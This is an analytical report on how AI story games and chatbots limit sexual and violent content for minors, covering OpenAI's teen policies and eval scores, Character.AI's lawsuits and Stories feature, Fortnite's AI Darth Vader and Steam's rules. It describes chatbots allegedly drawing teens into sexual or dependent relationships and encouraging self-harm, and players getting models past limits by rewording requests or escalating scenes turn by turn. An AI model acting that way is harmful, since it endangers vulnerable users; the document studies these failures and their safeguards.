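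The Model Spec's section on minors bars first-person sexual or violent role-play "even if it is non-graphic and non-explicit". AI Dungeon's Teen rating, by contrast, allows dating and flirting from age 13. A teenager who asks ChatGPT to play a shy classmate at a school dance should get a refusal, or perhaps an offer to write about the dance in the third person.

Some of this may affect story games, even though studios cannot buy ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI has trained its newer models to refuse romantic role-play with users known or predicted to be under 18. If a studio's system prompt states that players are aged 13 to 17, the model may also refuse to write the school dance in the studio's game. Leaving out the ages might get the scene written, but the studio would lose protections it has good reason to want.

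The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts. It ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after the new mode launched. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026, gave a verdict of "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play in the tests, so erotica had little to do with that verdict. The failures the Institute describes are mainly parental alerts that never arrived, missed referrals for users in crisis, and a chatbot that still talked like a friend. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media complained to Futurism that the new version isn't "acting that differently" from the old one (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

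The testers registered some accounts as adults and then behaved like teenagers for many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen mode, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. This bears directly on the shelved adult mode, because a child who wants erotica is the kind of user who would register as an adult. The Institute's summary doesn't say how many accounts there were, and testers following a script may not give the same signals as a real 13-year-old, so the result isn't an estimate of the error rate. The Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says they have no influence on its results.

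### How often the models break the rules

OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations based on real cases that earlier models handled badly. A grader checks whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policy. In the general tests, the model runs without the separate filters that protect ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, was the first document of its kind to include tests written for users under 18. The table gives the share of answers that complied with the policy.

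| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, general | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Sexual content about minors | 93.9% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Gore, general | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content, users under 18 | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Gore, users under 18 | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |

Sol broke the general rules on sexual content in 8.6% of these conversations, almost three times as often as the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway and relied on a filter to keep graphic erotica from ChatGPT's users. The document concerns ChatGPT, so the same filter may not cover a studio's game.

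The under-18 results look better, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference from the older models, so the small gains on sexual content could be due to chance. Gore remained a weak point, with about one answer in eight breaking the rules for teenagers. That matters more for most fantasy games than the figures on sex.

OpenAI deliberately picked hard cases, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary play. They give a better idea of what a persistent user could achieve. If a teenager made 20 requests as hard as those in the test, and each had an independent 2.9% chance of getting a prohibited answer from Sol, the chance of getting at least one would be about 45%. With Luna, it would be about 28%. Filters outside the model would reduce both figures.

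In September OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and built the rules for minors into its later training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including sexual content and gore. The largest gains were in other categories, such as eating disorders.

These scores don't measure whether a model is too strict. A model that refused to write even a kiss would score 100%, because it would never produce prohibited sexual content. OpenAI measures needless refusals separately, and says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and adds fewer judgmental caveats. That result covers legitimate requests in general, so a studio that sells romance would have to use its own scripts to test how often the model refuses love scenes that the policy allows.

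### Whether adults should get the erotica

One argument for an adult mode is that written erotica is legal for adults in many countries and bookshops sell it. OpenAI also accepts that it should limit intellectual freedom only when it must. There is plenty of demand, too. Gupta and colleagues found many explicit requests among ChatGPT users, and Axios cites a Brigham Young University finding that about one in five American adults has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner. A blanket refusal also affects people like CabbieCat, who used AI Dungeon to write about childhood abuse.

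The strongest argument against allowing erotica is that it would reach minors. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, so at the reported error rate, OpenAI would have given explicit material to a great many children. If 1% of users (an invented figure) were minors who wanted erotica, and the system missed a tenth of them, a million children would have received it. Adults can find erotica elsewhere, which makes the restriction easier to justify.

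The advisers' concern about attachment applies to adults too, but more to some products than others. The users who grieved over Replika had spent months with one character who addressed them as a partner. Someone who reads or even steers a love scene between Ada and Tom has less reason to become attached to the software. OpenAI plans to research explicit chats and emotional attachment, so its findings may not apply well to fiction. A vendor could reasonably allow explicit scenes in third-person stories while still refusing to play a user's lover, although players would certainly try to turn those stories into romantic roleplay with the model.

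Reputation is a weaker argument in principle, but it may influence vendors more in practice. A story game pays a large vendor very little compared with the vendor's business customers, and a single scandal over a child could drive some of those customers away. The vendor therefore has a commercial reason to refuse even material that it considers harmless. Tracey Follows, a futurist quoted by Axios, expects most large vendors to stay out of erotica for such reasons and smaller companies to take the business. If she is right, OpenAI's decision will keep erotica away from minors on ChatGPT, but some of them will look for it at companies that have less to lose and may check ages less carefully.

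## Character.AI's replacement of chat with branching stories for minors

In November 2025 Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, stopped users under 18 from typing freely to those characters and offered them branching stories instead. It had already tried filters and a milder model for teenagers, but the complaints continued. Character.AI acted under pressure from bereaved families and state governments, whereas Latitude had changed its rules in 2021 at its vendor's demand.

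### A service built on users' characters

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Users give a character a name, a voice and a personality, and other people can talk with it. Much of the talk is fiction, often romance. Because the character addresses the user directly and the conversation has no set ending, a chat can be a detective story, a love affair or a companionship that lasts for months.

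Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in October 2025, and fewer than 10% said they were under 18, according to chief executive Karandeep Anand in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports a similar share from company records that state attorneys general later cited, with more than 2.1 million declared minors among 21.6 million American accounts. Both figures rely on self-reported ages, so the true share of minors was probably higher.

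### The lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families later sued, including one that alleged their daughter had told a chatbot she felt suicidal and that it did not direct her to help, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*.

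A filter against explicit text would address only part of this problem. It should not block a message like "I missed you today", yet a lonely teenager who reads that every evening may come to depend on the character that sends it.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in the Garcia case, let most of the suit go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas its characters express. She also declined to hold at that early stage that the characters' words were protected speech. Under that reasoning, a family can more easily sue a studio over a missing age check than over a dark plot.

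Courts have also refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). This American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. It fits chatbots poorly because a user may invent the character, but the company's model writes the replies.

Character.AI had settled with Garcia by June 2026, so no jury decided whether the chats contributed to her son's death.

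Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026, and as of mid-October was still the only state whose attorney general had done so. The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbots made unwanted sexual advances to children, took part in sexual role-play with them and trivialised violence and self-harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, other states will probably be able to adapt the complaint to their own laws.

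A less redacted version of the complaint, made public in October 2026, describes 2025 conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce that behavior. One reporter's test of a later version of the chatbots can't refute the complaint, but it is mild evidence that the company's newer safeguards have some effect.

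### From a milder model to a ban

Character.AI first tried to change what its characters said to minors. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued. In December 2024 it moved teenagers to a separate model it had trained to be more cautious, particularly about romance. Teenagers could still talk with a character every day for as long as they liked.

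On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, minors could chat for a limited time each day, starting at two hours and then decreasing, according to Fortune (2025). The initial limit allowed 14 hours a week, so the interim restriction did little to address attachment beyond preparing users for the end of open-ended chat.

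Unlike Replika's users, Character.AI's teenage users had almost four weeks to finish a story or say goodbye. The drawback was that they still had access during that time to a product the company had already decided was wrong for them.

### How Stories works

Character.AI launched Stories as a replacement for chat on the same day it barred minors from chatting. A player picks two or three characters and a genre, then either writes a premise or has the AI generate one. The AI describes a scene, and the player advances the story by choosing from a menu. Adults can use Stories too, but the company pitched it at teenagers (Roth, 2025, *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats*).

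TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes trying a ready-made story about Princess Ira, a vampire who works in a magical café while hiding from the Royal Guards. Each part came with an illustration. The plot passed through fixed waypoints, and the reviewer had to pick one of three actions at each.

Suppose a guard sits down at Ira's table (the rest of this scene is invented). In an open chat, a 14-year-old player can type that Ira flirts with the guard. If the model changes the subject, the player can type that the two kiss and ask what happens next. The model then has to continue a story that includes the kiss, and the player can push the scene a little further on every turn.

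In Stories, the player might instead see these options:

- Serve the guard and hope he doesn't look up.
- Slip into the kitchen.
- Drop the tray to distract him.

None of the actions on the menu includes a kiss, and the player can't add one. A player who wants romance can only choose the friendliest action and hope the next menu offers more. The player also can't reword a request until the model complies, which is the usual way around a model's refusals.

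The menu greatly reduces what a player can ask for. Ten decisions with three options each allow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ routes through a story. A single typed turn of ten words from a 5,000-word vocabulary allows about $10^{37}$ inputs, though most would be nonsense.

Waypoints reduce the amount of text further because the routes rejoin. If the passage after each choice depends only on that choice, a story with ten waypoints needs ten scenes and 30 outcomes. At 150 words each, that is 6,000 words, which an editor could read in half an hour. Character.AI could review ready-made stories almost as fully as Heart's Choice reviews its romance novels, if it stores the text instead of generating it again for each player.

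When a teenager types a premise into a free-text box, such as "Ira is secretly in love with the captain of the guard", nobody can read the resulting story in advance. But the company has to check only one typed text per story, so there are fewer false positives than in a chat. If an input filter wrongly blocks 1% of innocent texts (an invented rate) and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 10% of ten-turn chats but only 1% of stories.

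### What can still go wrong in a story

The model can still write an unsuitable passage without being prompted to, and any options it writes can be unsuitable too. A player can also steer the story toward romance by always picking the most romantic of three options, though more slowly than by typing.

Even a low error rate would produce many unsuitable stories at scale. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in 1,000 generated passages is unsuitable after all the checks, that a story has 12 passages, and that 500,000 teenagers each play one story a week. If the errors are independent, about 1.2% of stories, or some 6,000 a week, would contain at least one unsuitable passage. Players can also replay a story to explore other branches and share the results on the app's feed, so some would find such passages by looking for them, and others would see those their friends had shared.

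A menu of choices makes the output easier to check. Stories pauses at every choice, so the company can generate a whole passage, check it and replace it if necessary before the player sees any of it.

In a complaint filed about six weeks after Stories launched, Kentucky alleges that the feature shows minors "explicit and romantic relationships and violence". The complaint's introduction gives no example. Romance and violence alone wouldn't prove much, since Ira's story involves a vampire and armed guards, and AI Dungeon's Teen rating also allows some romance. An explicit sex scene in Stories would be a serious failure, but the allegation is hard to assess without the text of such a scene.

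Stories probably does more to limit attachment than to limit unsuitable content. The player directs two or three characters through a plot that ends, so no character is an ongoing companion. A teenager could still cast the same favourite in every story, but that is more like rereading a novel than having a partner.

AI Dungeon lets teenagers type freely and relies on its filters. That is easier to defend for a fantasy adventure with many characters than for a private chat with one character. Character.AI could perhaps have allowed free typing in stories with a plot and an ending, but its users came for conversation, and many would have tried to turn the stories back into chats.

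### What happened afterwards

The ban affects only users Character.AI identifies as minors. The company's own software estimates age from the kinds of character a person talks to and other data from the site and outside companies, according to *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report in The Verge. Anyone the software identifies as a minor loses open-ended chat immediately. Adults mistaken for minors can regain access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company, or a government document if the selfie is inconclusive, PiunikaWeb reports.

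Kentucky alleges that children can still easily access the chats by entering a false birthdate or by other means. Other states agree that minors can evade the restriction. Neither the complaint's introduction nor the accounts of the states' filing give a rate, and it matters whether the software misses 2% of minors or half of them. A false birthdate should work less well against software that monitors behavior than it did against Replika's sign-up form, at least once the child has used the account for a while.

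Some adults have complained of being mistaken for minors. Robo Rhythms' *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out* reports that younger-looking adults regularly post on Reddit about being stuck in a view-only mode. The blog gives no numbers and says most adults pass with a quick selfie, so this is evidence that wrongful lockouts happen, but not that they are common.

Little is known about how teenagers responded to the change. TechRadar's reviewer, an adult with 25 years' experience as an editor, found Stories "a bit restrictive" and wrote that teenagers want open-ended chat. Character.AI has released no usage figures for Stories that would show whether its young users accepted the replacement, lied about their age or left for a service with weaker limits.

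The nonprofit Common Sense Media rated Character.AI an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers in April 2025, seven months before Stories existed, so the rating doesn't cover Stories. It also said that talking with characters might ease loneliness, but warned that the evidence is shaky. If it does, the ban on chat also took something useful from teenagers who were in no danger.

### Whether Stories was an admission

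Child-safety advocates praised the ban when Character.AI announced it, but there were doubts about how the age check would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). When Stories appeared, some advocates called the change "an admission" about the company's product, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025). In their view, if the company could offer fiction without open-ended chat, it could have done so before any child came to harm.

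Anand presented the ban as an example for the industry. He told The New York Times that for teenage users, "chatbots are not the way for entertainment", and that there were much better ways to serve them. The company promised that Stories would not reuse sensitive material from old chats.

Anand concedes most of what the critics wanted about the present, because a company that thought its chats were safe for teenagers would hardly make his statement. The statement is weaker evidence that the company knew of the danger earlier, since a company can also withdraw a product because of new evidence or because lawsuits have made it too expensive to sell. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective, since companies might otherwise put off repairs. But by October 2025 the Garcia suit was a year old and the company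 had already changed its service for minors at least twice, so it can't plausibly say that the risk was new to it.

The objection may also apply to adults, who kept access to chat, since an 18-year-old can become as dependent on a character as a 17-year-old. The usual defence is that adults may take risks for themselves. This is reasonable for fiction, but weaker if the design encourages dependence that users don't expect.

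### Disney's demand

A month before the ban, Character.AI gave in much faster to Disney, which owned some of the characters that users had turned into chatbots without its involvement. Disney demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove all Disney characters, and Variety reported on 1 October that Character.AI said it had done so. The Kentucky complaint quotes Disney's letter, which called the chatbots in some cases "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children" and complained of damage to Disney's reputation.

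As the owner of its characters, Disney could object to their unlicensed use regardless of the scene or the user's age, without showing that any child had been harmed. Its demand reached further than the limits on minors because adults lost the characters too, but it covered much less content, since romances with original characters remained available. Kentucky's complaint also names characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street, whose owners would have to make their own demands.

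Limits on copyrighted characters are hard to enforce on a service where users create the characters. The service can easily delete a chatbot called Elsa, but for an unnamed ice queen with a younger sister it has to judge how much resemblance is too much. A strict filter would also remove original characters. Story games with player-made scenarios face the same problem, and rights holders have more reason to complain if they dislike the content.

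In October 2026, Disney agreed to make the opening bid for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property. It won the licence and some of the company's legal claims for $20 million.

### Whether a buyer must keep the limits

The licence was for sale because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The ban may have cost it some income, but declared minors made up less than a tenth of its users, and it had larger problems. In court, the company cited high costs and possible liability from lawsuits, and Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that it was still losing a great deal of cash.

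Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and users' data in any sale. They had earlier tried and failed to agree terms with the company. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states object that the existing limits are voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. They also point out that the chat ban does not cover Stories. They want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to check ages by more than a typed birthdate.

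On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the service. The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International (2026). Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023 (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

Under the sale terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. If the company follows those terms, the teenagers it designed Stories for will lose their accounts a little over a year after they lost the chats. Minors whom the software misclassified as adults will keep their accounts and open-ended chat. This group may be large, because the states told the court that the company had probably misclassified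 a significant amount of minors' data as adults' data.

The announcement covers existing accounts. It does not commit the buyer to turning away new teenage users, or to keeping the ban if it accepts them. State regulators oppose the terms of the sale. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of that month.

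## Talking characters in Fortnite and other large games

Disney let Epic Games put an AI-voiced Darth Vader into the shooting game Fortnite some months before it made Character.AI delete chatbots based on Disney characters. The character swore at a player on 16 May 2025, its first day in the game. Epic kept the feature and later gave outside developers tools to make talking characters, but it forbids them to make one that acts as a player's date.

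### How Vader worked

In Battle Royale, Fortnite's best-known mode, players fight until one player or team is left. A player who defeated Darth Vader could recruit him, and the whole team could then take turns talking to him about the Force or about tactics. According to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 turned them into speech in the voice of James Earl Jones. Jones, who voiced Vader in the original films, died in 2024, and his family approved the use of his voice.

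Each reply was text before it became speech, so Epic could filter it much as a text game would. But the filter had to be quick, because a player in a gunfight won't wait long for an answer.

Epic told Game File that it had written instructions and filters to stop replies that broke Fortnite's community rules or could harm players (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*). Someone who searched the game's code found prohibitions on romantic and sexual language, politics, negative body image and child exploitation, among other subjects. Kotaku, citing a similar search, adds gambling and V-Bucks, the game's currency, to the list. Disney said that it and Epic had designed the feature to protect players and Disney's intellectual property, but neither company said in its announcement who asked for which limit.

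Conversation with Vader was off by default for children. Players under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission.

### The swearing and the fix

Vader used the f-word within hours of his arrival, and a recording spread online. According to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes. Epic probably changed the character's instructions or a word filter, since nobody could have retrained Google's model in that time.

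Epic's block on swearing was narrow, and Kotaku reports that players still got Vader to say slurs after it was in place. In another clip he appeared to say an anti-gay slur, which Epic corrected separately.

The clips don't show how often Vader misbehaved, because many players were trying to provoke him and posted only their successes. Even a tiny failure rate could have produced them. If players had 10 million exchanges with him on the first day, and one reply in 100,000 contained an obscenity (both figures are invented), he would have sworn about 100 times. If 50 testers had each talked to him for eight hours before release, at one exchange a minute, they would have had 24,000 exchanges. Assuming failures were independent, the testers would have had about a 21% chance of hearing even one obscenity.

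Swearing should still have been the easiest failure for Epic to prevent. A word list can detect expletives reliably, even though it is poor at detecting sexual scenes, and false positives would hardly matter because Vader's dialogue never requires those words.

A word list would not have blocked some of Vader's other replies. Asked whether he spoke Spanish, he called it "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders". He told one player that their performance suggested they were adopted, and agreed with another player that the game's officially licensed Jeep served little purpose. Vader is supposed to be contemptuous, so a filter has to let him sneer at a player's aim but not at the player's language or family. This requires checking what each reply means, and a second model used for that check will sometimes make mistakes.

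If a player kept trying to make Vader break his limits, he left the squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again in that session. This penalty is mild compared with Latitude's 2021 bans, so applying it by mistake does little harm. Leaving also suits Vader's character, and few players will be hurt by it the way Replika's users were when companions they had known for years turned cold.

Disney said that Epic stored neither the audio nor a transcript of these conversations. Epic therefore had no archive of private conversations that its staff could read or a contractor could leak, the two things that most angered AI Dungeon's players. But it presumably had to learn about failures from players' reports and clips on social media.

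### The actors' complaint

Three days after the launch, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge with the federal National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, a company that Epic owns (*Charge Against Employer*, 2025). In its public statement, the union objected that Llama had replaced human performers, including those who had imitated Vader's voice in earlier games, without giving notice or bargaining over terms. It had no quarrel with the Jones estate, and its complaint wasn't about the swearing. In *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, the law firm Proskauer also describes the dispute as being about the process rather than the technology.

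Actors have a stake in content limits because a voice model can speak lines that the actor never saw. Jones had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice before he died, but he can't have approved the particular sentences it would produce. A living actor could ask for a list of things the voice must not say.

Epic took more care over consent the next year. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) says that independent actors recorded the voices for 36 Fortnite characters and agreed to this use. Epic planned to approach the guilds next, along with actors who had already voiced Battle Royale characters.

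### Epic's rule on romance

Much of Fortnite now consists of islands, games that outside developers build with Epic's tools and publish inside Fortnite. Within days of Vader's swearing, Epic announced that these developers would be able to add AI characters too, as TechSpot reported. Developers could test the feature, called conversations, from 16 April 2026 and publish islands that use it from 30 July.

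A developer writes a persona, which describes the character and serves as the model's system prompt. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) introduced a rule against creating a character who acts as a date, a lover or any "other intimate companion". The rule also bans personas designed to give medical or mental-health guidance. California's law on companion chatbots may have influenced Epic's wording, since it exempts game characters only if they talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health or explicit sex.

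Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) allow romantic themes on islands as long as any sexual suggestion is neither strong nor frequent. They ban full nudity and any form of sexual activity.

Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* includes a sample character, Gizellda, a fortune-teller in her forties with a dry wit. The table applies the rules to some hypothetical uses of the character.

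| What the developer makes | Result |
|---|---|
| The model plays Gizellda, who predicts that the village baker will fall in love | Allowed |
| The model plays Gizellda, who is happily married to the baker | Allowed |
| The model plays Gizellda, who is the player's girlfriend | Banned |
| Gizellda speaks only scripted lines and goes on a chaste date with the player | Apparently allowed |
| Gizellda has a sex scene with anybody | Banned |

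Epic seems to allow the scripted date because its ban applies only "when using conversations", and it has a separate tool for dialogue that developers write in advance. The distinction makes sense because someone can read every line of a scripted date before a child plays it.

Some of Epic's other rules are stricter than the one on romance. Islands may not refer to alcohol in any form, so a generated innkeeper may not offer a traveller ale, though such scenes are common in fantasy fiction. Sexual expletives are also banned, a rule that Vader's dialogue would have broken on his first day.

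### How Epic enforces it

Epic checks the characters' replies with safety filters. If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, for example, the character should direct them to professional help. In April 2026 Epic was using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes models that Epic hosts itself. If Epic has stopped using Google's service, it can change the model's limits without waiting for a vendor.

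Parents have to turn on a setting before their children can talk to AI characters. Players can report a reply, which sends Epic a text log of the conversation. Epic otherwise keeps no transcripts.

Epic Games decides case by case how to penalize developers who break the rules. Penalties range from a warning, through lost visibility, disabled content and loss of publishing rights, to a permanent ban. A permanently banned developer may also lose the games and virtual items they have bought, so the financial loss could be large even if their island earned little.

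Player reports don't work well against forbidden romance, because players who enjoy Gizellda's flirting won't report it, though they may report her insults. AI Dungeon's review button has the opposite weakness, since it mostly identifies wrongly blocked text.

A character's persona is much easier to police than its conversations, because it's a short written document that Epic can presumably read on its own servers without listening to players talk. A persona that makes Gizellda the player's girlfriend would be easy to spot. A developer could instead describe her only as lonely and affectionate and leave players to start a romance, but Epic also forbids designing a persona to get around its restrictions.

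A lasting attachment is unlikely even if the filters fail. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains that the model's session clears after each round, so Gizellda would have no record of the player in the next one.

Epic protects well-known characters even more tightly. Conversations don't work on brand islands. Since 30 July, developers also can't edit the personalities of 17 of Fortnite's own characters, including the banana-man Peely. They can use Peely as Epic wrote him, but they can't make him cruel or amorous. Epic is in Disney's position here, because it owns a character that other people want to write lines for.

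Roblox, another platform where outside developers make the games, assigns responsibility according to who supplies the AI. Roblox's *Generative AI* says that the company checks the inputs and outputs of its own text generator and withholds anything that breaks its standards. Developers who bring in another company's AI are responsible for what it produces. Roblox also promises not to punish users when an innocent input leads to a prohibited output. Such a rule would have helped in 2021, when Latitude banned players for sentences that its model had written.

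### How a description made a character flirt

A character can also turn romantic because of how its creators described it. In March 2024 the French publisher Ubisoft showed a prototype called NEO NPC (short for "non-player character"), in which players spoke into a microphone to characters such as Bloom, an environmentalist. Ubisoft says a writer created each character's personality, backstory and way of speaking, and kept adjusting them once the model began to improvise.

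The team described one character as a physically attractive woman. Her answers became "flirtatious and seductive", and the team had to "reprogram" her, data scientist Mélanie Lopez Malet said (Kotaku Australia, 2024).

The likely cause is the way a language model learns. It continues a text as similar texts in its training data continued, and fiction tends to dwell on a woman's beauty when she is about to be somebody's love interest. Suppose that 5% of the dialogue by women in the training data is flirtatious. Suppose also that a mention of the speaker's beauty accompanies 60% of the flirtatious dialogue but only 10% of the rest. All three figures are invented. Among the women described as beautiful, the share of dialogue that is flirtatious is

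$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = 0.24$$

One adjective raised the share from 5% to 24%, even though it doesn't describe how the woman behaves. The effect can then grow, because each flirtatious line becomes part of the text the model continues and makes another more likely.

Ubisoft's prototype filtered toxic and inappropriate things that players said, and its characters stopped cooperating with a player who antagonised them. Neither measure would have helped here, because the problem came from the studio's own description and could have arisen even with a polite player.

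Removing any mention of a character's beauty from her description is safer than telling the model not to flirt, because the description would keep encouraging flirting and models tend to follow instructions less closely as a conversation grows. Players can see what she looks like, so the description seldom needs to include her beauty. Her job, what she wants from the player and whom she distrusts are more useful. Epic's description of Gizellda includes her clothes and age, which would help if a player asked about them, but doesn't mention whether she is attractive.

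Lopez Malet's story is a single anecdote, and NEO NPC was a demonstration rather than a game on sale. But Digital Trends' *Ubisoft’s impressive smart NPC demo reveals AI’s quiet gender bias problem* (2024), by a reporter who tried the demo, also raises concerns about bias. Ubisoft followed NEO NPC with another voice demonstration, Teammates, according to ISPR's *First-person report*.

### Characters that players can talk round

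Epic suggests that developers could make a guard who opens the city gates once a player convinces him that they are worthy. The model returns its decision as a value, and ordinary program code opens the gates. Although the code doesn't make the guard any harder to fool, it limits what he can do if he is fooled. He can't hand over the treasury, for example, if the developer never wrote that action.

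*Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game from the Chinese company NetEase, was released worldwide in November 2025. Players could befriend some minor characters by typing to them. Soon after the release, some players falsely claimed to have already done a favour, and the characters believed them. The model had little information beyond the player's claim.

A studio can fix that sort of cheating by having the program check whether the player really fetched the medicine. Courtship is almost entirely talk, so the program has no similar event to check. It could look up whether a player who claims to be engaged to a character really is, but a player who charms the character for half an hour has made no claim to verify. A studio that wants no romance therefore has to rely on the persona, the model's training and the filters.

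### Why these characters are narrower than AI Dungeon's

Fortnite has a Teen rating in North America, and younger children play it with their parents' permission. Each island gets its own age rating, based on a questionnaire its developer fills in, but no island may exceed Fortnite's maximum rating. Fortnite has no equivalent of AI Dungeon's Unrated tier for adults.

Individual settings would be hard to use for a character like Vader. AI Dungeon can write a milder story for one player than for another because each usually plays alone. A Fortnite squad may include a 30-year-old and a 12-year-old who share the same Vader, so he has to suit the 12-year-old.

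The licence further limits what Vader can say. Jones's voice and Vader's name are worth a great deal to Disney outside Fortnite, and an obscene clip could damage both even if every player who heard it was an adult. Epic could also lose far more than one character if Disney became unhappy, because the two companies work together on much larger Star Wars events in the game.

These limits do little harm to Fortnite, because people play it mainly to shoot at each other and build things, and a Vader who refuses to flirt is still useful in a fight. Epic can therefore set its filters to block a lot of harmless talk to catch a little that is harmful. AI Dungeon can do this much less freely, because the generated text is nearly the whole game.

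## Steam's rule on text generated during play, and the card networks

Epic can set its own rules for Fortnite because it owns the game and the tools for building islands. A studio that sells on Steam has to satisfy Valve, and Valve depends on the companies that handle its card payments. Valve's rules allow games to generate text during play, but not sexually explicit text. In July 2025, after a campaign group complained to the payment companies, Valve also banned content that might break those companies' rules.

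### What Valve asks developers

Valve introduced its AI rule for Steam in January 2024. Valve reviews AI content made before release the same way it reviews other content, checking that nothing is illegal or infringing and that the game matches its marketing. If a game generates content during play, the developer must also describe the "guardrails" that stop the AI from producing illegal material. Valve also gave players a way to report illegal content from inside these games, according to the announcement quoted by Game Developer.

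Valve rewrote the form in January 2026. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that developers don't have to disclose tools such as coding assistants, but must still say whether a game generates text, images or audio during play. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) bases that figure, which is for October 2026, on a community analysis of 63,600 games. The share was 1.7% in January 2024. A game with a single AI-made picture would count, so the share of games that run on a language model is presumably much smaller.

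The question about guardrails covers only illegal content, so it may not apply when a cosy romance turns into a graphic torture scene. Another part of the survey covers mature content that players may encounter. A developer can answer that part accurately for a scripted game but has to guess for one that generates text during play. Listing everything the model could write would make a fairy tale look like an adult game, but if the studio listed only what it intended, it would leave out content that players can get the model to write.

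Valve also requires developers to disclose adult content in the files they upload, even if players can't reach it. This rule works for a hidden nude picture, but a model running on a vendor's servers isn't in the upload, and an open-weight model contains no finished scenes for a reviewer to read.

The answers can also go out of date. If a vendor updates its model, the game may start to generate more explicit love scenes without any change by the developer, who may not notice. To change the answers after release, the developer must tell Steam Support what is different and how a tester can find it.

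### The ban on explicit scenes

Valve's documentation still barred live-generated explicit sex in March 2026. The company writes that it does not "want to ship Live-Generated AI Adult Only Sexual Content at this time", because the legal risks and the risks to customers are too great. The table combines this ban with Valve's general content rules.

| Scene | Written before release, by a person or an AI | Generated during play |
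|---|---|---|
| A kiss, or a night that the narrator skips | Allowed | Allowed, if the studio describes its safeguards |
| Explicit sex between consenting adults | Allowed with a label and an age gate, unless it breaks payment companies' rules | Barred |
| A battlefield amputation | Allowed if disclosed and not meant merely to shock | The same, with safeguards described |
| Sexual content about minors | Barred | Barred |

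A studio could therefore sell the explicit affair between Ada and Tom, the clock repairers, as a branching story written in advance, even entirely by a model, but not as a game that generates the same words during play. The distinction makes some sense because Valve can look up a fixed passage when somebody complains about it. It matters less before release, since Valve describes its review as brief and its staff are unlikely to read a long branching novel in full.

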